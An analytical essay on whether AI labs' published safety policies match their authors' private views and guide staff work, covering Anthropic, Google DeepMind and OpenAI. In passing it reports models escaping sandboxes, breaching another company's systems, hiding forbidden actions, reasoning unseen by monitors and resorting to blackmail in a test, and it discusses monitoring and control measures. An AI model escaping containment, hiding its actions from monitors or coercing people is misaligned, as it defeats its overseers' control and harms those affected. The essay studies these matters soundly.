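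A public safety document has at least four kinds of reader, and the lab may gain by choosing which of them to address together. Habu (2023), in *Essays on Strategic Communication*, studies a politician who can hold several events and choose who attends each. Her claim to share a voter's interests is more credible in front of another voter with opposed interests, because she may lose the other's vote by making it. Since her firm supporters need no persuading, she does best to meet them separately and to mix undecided voters who care about different issues. These groupings serve the speaker, but they don't necessarily give the audience the most information.

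A lab has a reason to prefer private messages when recruiting, because it needs only some of the people it approaches. Salcedo (2019), in *Persuading part of an audience*, found that a sender in this position can influence people by privately sending the target group the message most favourable to him and choosing what to tell everyone else so that this message is as credible as possible. A recruiter who talks to candidates one at a time can do this more easily than a lab that issues a public statement.

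Some readers decide together, as when Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve certain Risk Reports. *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) models a chairperson who investigates a project, decides whether to propose it and then needs enough votes. Once she proposes it, she wants every vote she can get, so she would tell each member in private whatever is most likely to persuade him. Members therefore learn only that she made the proposal. She could achieve at least as much with a public message as with private ones, and sometimes more. A lab that wants approval from several overseers has little to gain from briefing them separately, at least if its leaders can't commit themselves to reporting truthfully.

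The rule that honesty in private implies honesty in public is less reliable when there are more possible states. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that with three types of sender, private messages can convey some information even though no public message is credible. Real safety plans rarely fit into just two categories, sound or seriously flawed, so a public text may fail more often than the simplest model suggests.

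### When the outside stakes grow

The model predicts fairly definitely that a lab's public text will stop being honest if the lab has enough to lose from alarming outsiders, for instance because it has listed its shares on a stock market. In the earlier example, the staff values are (5, 3) and the outsider values are (−2, 4). If the outsider values grow in proportion while the staff values stay the same, the text remains honest until the outsider values are 2.5 times as large. At that point, the lab loses 5 when outsiders learn about a gap, which equals what it gains when staff learn about it. If the outsider values grow further, the loss exceeds the gain and one-sided discipline turns into subversion.

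Mutual discipline requires that the outsiders' stakes be neither too small nor too large. With staff values of (5, −1), the outsider values must stay between a quarter and 2.5 times their original size. Above that range the lab will hide a gap from everyone, and below it the lab will exaggerate danger to keep staff alert. A small start-up with few customers could therefore become more honest in public as outsiders start to matter to it, then less honest as they come to matter too much.

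The prediction depends on whether outsiders reward or punish a lab for admitting gaps, as well as on how much is at stake. If regulators fine labs for concealing gaps, or customers reward a lab for admitting them, greater outside attention makes the public text more honest. Informing staff may also become more valuable as a lab grows, because more people could waste their time on the wrong problem. The public text is at risk of becoming less honest only if the harm from alarming outsiders grows faster than the value of informing staff.

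If subversion occurs, Farrell and Gibbons expect the sender to tell the truth privately to the audience he can be honest with and reveal nothing to the other. A lab in this position would publish equally reassuring statements whether or not its plan had a gap, and staff would turn to internal documents for guidance. But if the lab would lose 50 instead of 8 from a leaked memo, honesty in the memo would be worthwhile only if the chance of a leak were no more than 10%, so the lab would probably show it to fewer people. Anthropic's decision to give its complete Risk Reports to fewer of its staff fits this pattern, although the company's stated concern about sensitive information would explain it equally well.

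## Whether the published account differs from what its authors say elsewhere

If outside readers push labs to soften their public texts, the people who write those texts should sound different when they speak for themselves. A few have spoken at length. Karnofsky posted his own account of RSP version 3 on the day Anthropic announced it, and Shah discussed Google DeepMind's technical approach in his December 2025 interview.

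A lab's official account can omit something its author says elsewhere, put it in softer words, or contradict what the author believes. Only a contradiction would show that the lab had misled its readers outright. Every short text omits things, so an omission matters mainly if the missing fact would have changed what a reader did.

Few people at AI labs publish such accounts, and those who do may be unusually frank or unusually content. Karnofsky and Shah also still worked for the companies they described, so they are unlikely to have disclosed anything that would badly damage their employers. Their accounts are therefore useful evidence where they differ from the official ones, but weak evidence where they closely match.

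### Anthropic's announcement and Karnofsky's post

Anthropic gave three reasons for replacing its old policy in February 2026: tests of dangerous capabilities had produced ambiguous results, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company acting alone would struggle to meet the requirements at the higher safety levels. Anthropic added that it could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

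Karnofsky agrees with most of Anthropic's published account, but it leaves out the "enormous amount of pressure" he had felt to judge that Anthropic's models were below the higher thresholds, or that its safeguards would be ready. Without one of those judgments, the old policy would have required a pause, which he thought could be "extremely damaging to the company" and would do the public little good.

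His assurance that the company hadn't made unreasonable calls is less comforting than it sounds, because this kind of pressure affects close calls. The downside of one answer might tip the decision, and nobody reviewing it afterwards would find it unreasonable.

The announcement gives a different impression of how Anthropic handles doubt. Anthropic wrote that when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, it had "taken a precautionary approach" and put the safeguards in place. This is true of ASL-3, which the company could reasonably introduce. Karnofsky was writing about higher thresholds, where precaution could have meant halting development for years. Together, the two accounts suggest that Anthropic was cautious when caution was practical, and that at least one senior employee worried about what would happen when it wasn't. A newly hired evaluator who read only the announcement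 wouldn't learn about that worry.

Karnofsky's post contains several other things that the announcement doesn't:

- He calls the move away from an implied promise to pause unilaterally the biggest change in the new version. Anthropic never used the word "pause" in its announcement and wrote instead of "more realistic unilateral commitments".
- He accepts that readers of the old policy could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and he holds the company responsible for that impression.
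- He reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, which helps explain why he considered the change urgent.
- He would have preferred a lower capability threshold for compulsory outside review of Risk Reports. The threshold is where it is partly because the drafters were short of time.
- Staff had debated whether the Roadmap would motivate people as strongly as the old commitments. Karnofsky was fairly optimistic but called it an open question.

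Anthropic also described some of the same facts more mildly than Karnofsky did. It wrote that the strongest safeguards "might prove outright impossible" without collective action. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve them in the time available without pausing, or restricting the models so severely that it amounted to a pause. Anthropic listed the ASL-3 standard among the policy's successes, but he considered the security half a mixed result.

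The two accounts come closest to contradicting each other over politics. Anthropic presented the political climate as one of three things that had made the old policy unworkable. Karnofsky wrote that the revision was not a response to a recent discovery that adequate regulation was unlikely. He had been pushing for it since February 2025, mainly to correct flaws in the design, and he thinks unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea. Both accounts can be right, since the political climate could be an obstacle without being a new one. But someone who read only the announcement might conclude that the old policy would have worked under a friendlier government, which Karnofsky doesn't believe.

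His post isn't a neutral check on the company's version, because he had spent a year arguing for the new policy and had reason to stress the faults of the old one. The pressure on risk judgements is one of his best arguments for abandoning the old policy. Still, the admission reflects badly enough on Anthropic that he is unlikely to have invented it.

### Karnofsky on writing for many audiences

People who saw the new policy before publication kept asking Karnofsky, in different ways, whether its wording would lead some important group to the wrong conclusion. He replied that there were many audiences, that people disagreed about how each would react, and that many readers would only skim. Whatever Anthropic wrote, he said, many people would think it sent the wrong message to someone important.

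He didn't claim to have solved this. He had tried to make sure the company's communications were honest and fair about what had changed and why, and he wrote his own post for "high-engagement readers". He added that anyone reading the post was probably not in the target audience for most of the other public material about the new policy.

Karnofsky wanted separate texts for separate readers, but he made his public. In the cheap-talk model, his post isn't a private message, because any regulator or journalist can open it. Anthropic couldn't safely tell skimmers one thing while its lead author told patient readers the opposite. This seems better than giving some readers a confidential version, since only the effort of reading keeps people from the fuller account.

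The arrangement helps staff less. Karnofsky wrote at the top that the views were his own, not Anthropic's, so an evaluator who feels pressure to find a model safe can cite a senior colleague's opinion but not the company's announcement.

Karnofsky was relaxed about what regulators might conclude from the change. They might decide that the industry-wide recommendations were "just cheap talk", because the companies making them didn't plan to follow them alone, or that companies can't keep the risk low without regulation. He thought there was a good deal of truth in both conclusions and saw little point in accepting the old policy's drawbacks to stop people from reaching them.

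Some readers suspected that the tone of Anthropic's announcement was too cheerful and asked why nobody sounded disappointed. Speaking for himself, Karnofsky said he was sad about the politics but excited about the new policy. On this point, at least, he was as upbeat as the announcement.

### Google DeepMind's plan and Shah's interview

Shah, the lead author of a hundred-page plan for preventing catastrophe, doesn't expect one, though readers of the plan might assume he does. He thinks fairly ordinary alignment techniques will probably prevent catastrophic misalignment, and he has seen no compelling argument that it would happen by default. He works on preventing it because he finds it plausible enough to justify a lot of effort.

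Shah's reasons partly concern how long training tasks last. Many researchers fear that developers will accidentally reward a model for deceiving them, and Shah agrees that this could easily happen. But he expects developers to train models by trial and error on tasks that last a week or a month at most. A model that learns to cheat on those tasks is learning to get a high score within that time, and it would need much longer-term goals to have any reason to seize power. Shah can't rule out that the habit would spread to longer-term goals.

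He also expects many problems to show up in weaker models first, while there is time to work on them. But he takes little comfort from the good behaviour of present models. His original worry was AI whose arguments people can't follow, and he didn't think such AI existed yet. He was speaking before the incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

None of this contradicts the published approach, which is a plan for preventing misalignment, not an estimate of its likelihood. But the paper will leave many readers more alarmed than Shah is, which is the reverse of what the MIRI author suspected at OpenAI. Shah's optimism is not the paper's hidden position either, since about 30 people put their names to it and the others may not share his view of the odds.

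The paper and the interview agree on scope, but Shah was blunter when speaking. The paper, which he co-wrote, leaves novel dangers from superintelligence to future work. In the interview, he said it would be "sheer hubris" to think anyone had identified every problem that superintelligence might raise, let alone solved them. His team usually plans between three months and five years ahead.

Shah gave the example of some philosophical puzzles about one's place in the universe, where the right belief depends partly on who is asking. A person and a perfectly aligned AI might rightly draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so people might be unwise to delegate such questions to the AI. He thinks this could matter before superintelligence arrives, but sees no reason to solve it now. A new researcher would learn more about what the team postpones from this example than from a general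 statement that some risks are out of scope.

Wiblin called the paper "pretty candid for a company position paper", noting that it is open about how soon AGI might arrive. When he asked Shah to highlight what Google DeepMind was committing to in it, Shah corrected the verb to "planning". The correction fits his distrust of commitments, and it also lets outsiders know to read the paper as a description of plans.

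Shah was less reassuring about the company than about the technology. A technical plan can list every defence that might help, but he said a company can take on only a few safety improvements at a time. He advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. In his view, the companies do care, but everyone is busy, so anyone who wants a change should specify it exactly and show that it won't damage anything else. Staff could use that advice when they propose a project, but it would be awkward to include in a document meant to build confidence in the industry.

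Shah also defended an omission in another official text, the safety report on Google's Gemini 3 Pro model. Mowshowitz had objected that Google relied on a cybersecurity test to conclude that the model was below the danger threshold, but published no figures from it. Shah answered that the test was robust enough to support the decision, but the team was still improving it. If the team published detailed results now, he said, it would have to explain in the next report why they were no longer comparable. He sees the report mainly as a record that Google has formally judged the model safe, and thinks readers who want to check the reasoning need outside auditors. Many readers want to use the report to hold Google to account, so they are bound to find the omission suspicious.

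Shah did complain that outside readers distort what labs can say, though not in the way critics describe. He distinguished between requests that improve safety and requests that a company merely show how much it cares. If outsiders reward visible effort, a company can announce that it spent 1,000 hours testing a model, even if it ignored the results. He said such demands force him into a "complicated dance of saying the things that will appease the people" who make them, and leave him less able to say what he thinks matters. This is an author's testimony that audiences affect what he says, but he was describing the audience most worried about AI, which was pushing him to show more concern rather than less.

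### Whether DeepMind's research bets added up

Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic complained that labs present separate research projects as though they formed one plan. Google DeepMind's safety team raised a similar doubt about its own work before outsiders did. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, published in October 2024, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan named the team's three big bets of the previous year and a half: amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise systems more capable than they are; frontier safety, which includes testing models for dangerous capabilities; and interpretability. They wrote that these bets "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk".

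The team explained that even if amplified oversight worked perfectly during training, a model might behave badly in situations unlike those it had trained on. Preventing that would take other work, such as training models on deliberately difficult cases and monitoring them in use. The team was therefore mapping a logical structure for the risk of misalignment and using it to decide what to research.

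In the summary, Shah and colleagues were also frank about disappointing results. They had tested debate, a form of amplified oversight in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. Theory suggested that if the debaters had information the judge lacked, a debate should be about as good as giving the judge that information directly, but in the experiments it was significantly worse. Debate didn't help weak judges at all when they had the same information as the debaters. Shah and colleagues blamed the models' poor judging and were trying to train better judges. They also reported that their research on how neural networks learn had mostly failed to improve safety as they had hoped, and that they would not invest more in it.

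In their 2025 technical approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues introduced two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using amplified oversight and training that holds up in unfamiliar situations. They also monitor the model and limit its access, so that it can do less harm if it is misaligned.

The team had publicly identified a gap before it published the plan, and parts of the new structure address that gap directly. This counts against the suspicion that the team had only arranged its existing projects under new headings. The 2024 summary and the 2025 paper also do not contradict each other, because the summary described a problem the team was working on and the paper contains the team's answer.

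The paper's tidy structure of 2025 was real, but it didn't show how far along each part was, so a well-developed line of research and a very young one looked equally solid. Shah said in the interview that the idea of treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, which belongs to the second line of defence, had been less developed when the team wrote the paper. By December he could describe it in much more detail, enough for an engineer to start building from. An AI agent would have its own identity, separate from the employee it works for, and only a few of that employee's permissions. It would have to request each further permission with a written justification, which investigators could later use as evidence if the agent had lied.

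This comparison tests candour less well than the others. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote on behalf of their team, on its own blog, so both texts are official. Their main readers in 2024 were other researchers who might build on the work and would want to know what failed.

### OpenAI before and after the summer of 2026

OpenAI's texts changed the most, but over a period of 20 months that included several alarming events. In March 2025, OpenAI regarded releasing AI systems as a way to make the next ones safer. It also foresaw that a future model might be too risky to release normally, in which case it might limit the model to trusted users or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. Both measures control who can use a finished system.

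The language had already become stronger by November. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. Even so, the general tone remained hopeful. In a joint statement in June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI was optimistic about AI but "clear-eyed about the risks".

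Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was concerned about a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and about early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox.

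OpenAI now treats a model as dangerous before any customer has used it. Its November account of how it manages risk starts with containing models in sandboxes during research, then covers monitoring them when its own staff use them, and only then discusses public release.

The other change is more fundamental. In 2025, OpenAI hoped that greater intelligence could help align superintelligence. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, partly because alignment may not be enough. Even if an AI system were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). That danger doesn't fit easily into any of the three categories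 OpenAI used in 2025, since nobody is misusing the system and it isn't misaligned.

OpenAI's 2026 position is hard to reconcile with its earlier one if the earlier one meant that releasing models and learning from them would be enough. But OpenAI had said in 2025 that it might be wrong and might change its approach. Revising its view after its models escaped from their sandboxes is different from publishing one view while its leaders held another. The MIRI author had asked for much blunter language in 2025, and OpenAI later moved some way towards it. That makes the criticism look better in hindsight, but doesn't prove that OpenAI was hiding what it thought.

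Pachocki's own statements are the closest thing to a test of this. Less than three months after the optimistic text he wrote with Altman, he published an essay under his own name, *An Alien Mind*. Fortune (2026) reported that he argued the risks were growing and neither the industry nor governments were ready. In an extract posted on OpenAI's community forum as *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, he called for "extreme caution" and wrote that internal results had led him to strongly expect that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development.

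The two texts differ strikingly in tone. But the summer's incidents happened between them, so outsiders can't tell whether Pachocki had changed his mind or could just speak more freely on his own. It would help to know when he saw those internal results. If he saw them before June, the joint text left out something important.

OpenAI soon quoted his call for extreme caution in a policy paper, where it also promised to work on international rules for when development should slow or stop. Altman said early in November that people must keep control over superintelligence, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*, and the official text appeared a few weeks later under almost the same title. At OpenAI in 2026, leaders' personal statements were a fair guide to what the company would say next. But a chief executive's personal opinion is hardly independent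 of his company, so the close match is weak evidence of candour.

More alarming words aren't necessarily more candid either. OpenAI wants shared limits partly so that cautious labs don't fall behind, and it said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Limits that also bind competitors would reduce that disadvantage, so the company has a commercial reason to warn people about superintelligence, alongside whatever its leaders sincerely believe.

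The new text also gives staff little practical guidance. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and thinks the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company didn't say where that limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen if a lab didn't. A researcher who studies monitoring might conclude from OpenAI's text that her work had become more important, but she wouldn't learn when to recommend stopping a training run.

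The guidelines on safety cases that OpenAI published in September would help her more. They cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so she would still have to ask a colleague how much of the standard applied to the run she was working on.

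## How researchers inside the labs use these documents

Staff can agree with everything their company publishes and still base their work plans on something else, such as a manager's request or last month's results. Outsiders rarely see what staff do at work, so they usually can't tell whether staff use the published text.

Most of the evidence about how researchers use these documents is testimony. The people who wrote a document are the most likely to talk about it, but they have a stake in its success. Colleagues who had no part in the writing are better witnesses, though few of them speak publicly. A lab's actions are better evidence than either. If a lab restricts an experiment on the day its policy requires it to, the policy probably influenced the decision. But outsiders learn of most such episodes from the lab's own announcements, which are less reliable about the lab's reasons than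 about its actions.

### What the authors report

In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar listed two detailed plans that Google DeepMind had published: the 2025 technical approach and a roadmap for AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do if it is misaligned. They said they had found this planning "very useful for organizing our work internally". Hardly anyone else at a lab has said so directly that a public safety document guides their work.

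Still, it is one sentence in a post that describes the team's achievements and advertises jobs, and Shah led the writing of the technical approach. He and Farquhar don't name a project that the team started or dropped because of either plan. The benefit may also have come from writing the plans. People who spend months agreeing on a hundred-page plan will probably work together better afterwards, even if they never reread it. Newcomers would miss that benefit because they can only read the plan.

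They make a more specific claim about the Frontier Safety Framework, which they believe played a key role in keeping Google aware of severe risks and in getting the company to start on safeguards well before it needed them. Their example is probes, small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. Adding probes to a product affects many parts of the system that runs the model, so the safety team needed time and help from engineers who had other work. Karnofsky described the same process behind Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. Both accounts come from authors, but from different companies. Shah also distrusts written rules in general, so he had no obvious reason to praise this one.

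Shah has also described how the framework lets evaluators skip some tests. Google sets its thresholds some way below the level of ability it considers dangerous. If the previous model stayed under the threshold a month ago, the next one is unlikely to have reached the dangerous level, so the team needn't repeat the tests before every launch. He makes an exception for a model's inclination to do harm, because small changes in training could alter it. He thinks staff should test for that before release if their safety argument depends on it.

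Shah and Farquhar also try to find rough measurements for concepts that are hard to measure, so that colleagues can make decisions that once needed a specialist. They worked with the research group Epoch AI on a way to estimate a model's overall ability, and they use it to choose which models most need assessing.

But a document can change what staff do without making their work more useful. Karnofsky warned that safety-minded employees often do much of the work a scaling policy creates, which can distract them from what should be their top priorities. And staff who carry out a measure they think is unreasonable may try to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose.

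### Two readings of ASL-3 security

In the best-documented failure of guidance, Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 security covered sophisticated insiders. The two readings required very different work.

Suppose the standard did cover a skilled engineer who works with the model weights every day and decides to sell them. Passwords and locked doors wouldn't stop her, because she already has access. Anthropic would have had to make sure that no employee could copy the weights alone. A second person would have had to approve each access and review any code that touched the files, and researchers would have needed tools for running a model without handling the weights directly. The company would also have needed its limits on outgoing data, and someone to monitor the people who administered the controls. These measures slow research, which helps explain why Karnofsky thought the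 goal unrealistic.

If the standard left such insiders out, the company only had to stop outsiders from breaking in or taking over an employee's account. That requires up-to-date laptops, approved software, hardware keys and close monitoring for unusual activity.

The disagreement therefore affected how people should have spent their time. The data limits were necessary but not enough under the broader reading, while Karnofsky thinks Anthropic could probably have done without them under the narrower one. A security manager who took the narrower reading might reasonably have moved some of the engineers to the small, dull fixes that Karnofsky fears the company neglected.

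Anthropic's published texts gave some support to the broader reading. Until May 2025, a footnote in the RSP explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a government or under its control, so a careful reader could infer that other insiders counted. In October 2024, Anthropic had published plans for an insider threat programme, multi-person approval for access to the weights, and simulated insider attacks. On 14 May, it amended the footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. That settled the question, but the company activated the standard the same month, so the amendment came too late to guide most of the preparation.

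Karnofsky is the only source for the confusion, and he doesn't say how many people held each view. But anyone can check the footnote's history, which shows that the text could be read either way.

Publishing a document sometimes helps to expose ambiguities that a confidential memo could also have contained. In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic described a threshold at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the speed at which AI systems improve or the productivity of researchers. The difference is large because progress also depends on computing power, and researchers who work twice as fast don't automatically get twice as many chips. Five weeks later, Anthropic specified that it meant the speed of improvement, so evaluators knew what to estimate.

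### What changes researchers' minds

Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about safety, including the risk of human extinction. According to Shah, it asked them what had changed their minds on the subject. All but one named an improvement in AI's abilities, such as the release of GPT-4, so at most one can have credited a document.

This is the nearest thing to a survey of ordinary staff, but it is weak evidence. Shah was speaking from memory and gave neither the number of respondents nor the date. The question was also about whether safety matters, not which project to work on next. A plan that persuades nobody of the danger might still help people who already believe in it organise their work. But a lab that wants to persuade sceptical engineers would probably do better to let them try the newest model than to rely on its statement of views.

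Similarly, the safety team seems to have revised its own plans twice after learning something about the models. It had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, a method of breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Shah and Farquhar report that the team tried the method on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of its effort elsewhere. The team had also avoided working on the alignment of current Gemini models, because that took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now does this work because it concluded that current models are probably similar enough to the ones that could greatly speed up AI research.

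Outside readers may also influence which experiments staff choose to run. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an anonymous member of Anthropic's alignment-science team telling the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus about a well-known exercise in which AI models resorted to blackmail in a fictional company. The researcher said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results vivid enough to make the risk seem real. This is one person's account of one study, which was not a safety policy. But if it is right, a new employee who saw the exercise featured in a public document couldn't assume that the team considered blackmail an especially important danger.

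### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created its Superalignment team and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. This should have been unusually practical guidance, because AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and a team leader could cite the published figure whenever another department wanted the same chips.

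The people who told Fortune in 2024 that the team never received this share also said that leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that May that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His account is harder to dismiss than an anonymous complaint because he gave his name and had just left the company. Neither account includes allocation records, which would settle the matter.

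The pledge was also hard to enforce from inside. OpenAI could have kept its word by supplying a quarter of the promised amount each year, or most of it in the last year, so a researcher whose request was refused in the first year couldn't prove that the company had broken its promise. And because the figure was based on what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, it would be a shrinking share of the total as the company bought more chips.

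OpenAI mentioned 20% again in August 2026, but for a different purpose. It estimated that its new monitoring of models in training and testing used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running the models) that it monitored. This monitoring had become a condition of certain training and testing runs, so a team that wanted to do those runs had to provide the computing power for it, whereas the Superalignment team had to ask for its share.

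### The Preparedness Framework in August 2026

There is clearer evidence that OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework internally. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, at which the framework requires safeguards even during development.

According to OpenAI, that judgement led the company to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, not only during training and evaluation. Work involving Astra also had to meet the strictest security rules, and on 18 August many experiments were still waiting for engineers to move them into safer environments. Safety and alignment experiments had priority. Researchers who had planned to test Astra that week would have learned what the framework required even if they had never read it.

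OpenAI was also tightening its safeguards because one of its models had breached another company's systems that summer, so outsiders can't credit the framework with everything that followed. The extra monitoring of Astra is the clearest example of the framework's effect, because OpenAI tied it to the threshold decision.

When OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August, however, it acknowledged that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the text dated from 2023. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) called the rulebook "outdated", which was harsher than OpenAI's own wording. But less than three months earlier, OpenAI had described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious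 risks.

A safety document can guide the work it covers and still leave staff without guidance on something just as urgent. Staff treated Astra differently, as the framework directed, but they also needed rules for less capable models that could use tools during research. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, and in August extended it to all evaluations and reinforcement learning with tools for models above a certain level.

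Reports conflict about who was left to carry out the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided responsibility for dangers such as biological and cyber risk among senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's publication, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and explained that research leaders for each subject all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

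Both sides agree that different people lead the work on different dangers, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. An evaluator who tests models for hacking ability may hardly notice the difference. It matters more to someone who finds a problem involving both hacking and models improving themselves, because she needs a colleague who looks at both. Constantin's article said no single team now had a complete view of the dangers, while OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain does. The framework wouldn't help this employee much, since it assigns oversight to the Safety Advisory Group, and somebody still has to do the daily work.

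### What happened to Anthropic's goals

Anthropic had completed two Roadmap goals by April 2026, both fairly easy. One was an internal report on how long to keep customers' data, which affects how well the company can detect misuse. The report led to a major project. In May, Anthropic decided not to set a public deadline to push the project along, because it expected "other internal processes" to keep the work moving.

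The Roadmap may have mattered more for the experimental security project that Anthropic postponed in May. The project aimed to learn what the company's work would be like on computers cut off from outside networks. Early discussions had left Anthropic sceptical that such isolation was feasible within one or two years, but it kept the goal. By October, staff had built prototype environments and run real work in them to see how much productivity would suffer. They had also listed the controls they would need and begun installing them, and they planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

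A doubtful project with no published deadline could easily have disappeared in those five months. That is a guess, since the project's supporters may have rescued it for other reasons. Staff also didn't follow the text closely. They largely put aside physical security, which was part of the goal, in favour of other work.

In October, Anthropic dropped another goal because the work had proved unhelpful. It had planned to check samples of its training data regularly for conflicts with Claude's constitution, a public document describing the character and principles it wants the model to have. Staff ran the check and found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. They stopped doing it routinely, and a later repeat also found nothing. Anthropic admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended, and retired the goal while it considered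 which alignment goals work best. Staff had acted on the goal before dropping it, though outsiders can't verify what they found.

When Anthropic reviewed the RSP's first year in October 2024, it found that evaluators had replaced some of the tests named in the policy with ones they thought better. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model answer several times and keeping its best answer, so they might have underestimated the model's abilities. In one area the tests weren't designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed both a more flexible policy and better tracking. In these cases people had used the policy mainly to check the work afterwards, so a new evaluator who planned her tests from it would have worked differently from her colleagues.

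### A text written for peers

Labs also publish documents for other researchers, and some of these rank priorities, which general statements usually don't. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a complete account of how neural networks work. Over the past year it has turned towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

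Lindsey gives two reasons why tools that inspect a model's internal activity are more urgent now. First, people often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Second, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

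A new researcher on this team could use the text to choose between a project that might produce a detector for unspoken bad intentions by next summer and one that would map a small part of a network in complete detail. The text makes clear which is closer to the team's current aims, whereas *Core Views* described interpretability only as a big and risky bet.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025. Their team would try to solve problems directly on the path to safe AGI, and would choose those it was better placed than others to solve. The second condition gives employees a reason to turn down interesting work, which public statements rarely do.

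Both texts are public, so a journalist can read them. But their writers assume a specialist reader and cover one team's work, which makes it easier to be exact and to admit failure. Readers who work on the same problems are also quick to notice exaggeration. The tone can be quite informal. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved tool for reading the concepts inside a model. Their report appears in *Circuits Updates*, on a page where Anthropic's team asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks "at a lab meeting".

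However, both strategy texts describe changes the teams had already made during the previous year, so researchers who took part in those changes didn't need a public post to learn about them. The posts are more useful to people who arrive later or work elsewhere, but nobody has yet reported whether new staff at either lab use them to plan their work.

### Asking the new hires

Nobody appears to have published a survey of which safety documents lab researchers consult, or when one last changed their plans. The labs could answer part of this from existing records. Anthropic, for example, lets employees ask informally about possible breaches of the RSP. If it published the number of questions about each clause, outsiders could see which parts staff read closely and which parts confuse them.

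A better test would concentrate on new staff, because they have the most to learn from a written text. After three months in the job, each new researcher would spend fifteen minutes answering a few questions without looking anything up:

- What are your team's three highest priorities?
- What has the team decided not to work on?
- Where did you learn this?

The lab would then compare the answers with the public document and with how the team divided its people and computing power during those three months.

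| New hires' answers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Match the document and the staffing | The document describes the work accurately, though they may have learned it from colleagues |
| Match the staffing only | They learned the priorities at work, and the document is out of date or too vague |
| Match the document only | They believed the document, and it misled them |
| Match neither | Nobody has explained the priorities clearly |

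Recruits who can name their team's real top priority may not have learned it from the document. A lab could test this by having a random half of its recruits study the document in their first week, and giving it to the others only after an interview that asks everyone to name that priority. With 40 people in each group, a difference as large as 80% correct among the readers and 50% among the others would rarely occur by chance. A gap of ten percentage points could easily be luck, so the lab would need to combine many teams or wait for more recruits. Some people in the second group would read the public text anyway, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

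Recruits may tell a manager what they think she wants to hear, so someone outside the team should ask the questions. The evaluators now embedded at some labs could do it and publish only the totals, which would reveal little about any secret project.

A lab that expected the test might also teach its recruits to recite the list. The interviewer could guard against that by describing a disputed case and asking what the policy requires. Before May 2025, she could have asked Anthropic's new security engineers whether the ASL-3 standard covered a colleague who already had access to the weights. If their answers had split evenly, the company would have known it needed to rewrite the footnote.

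## What happens when a promise becomes costly or legally binding

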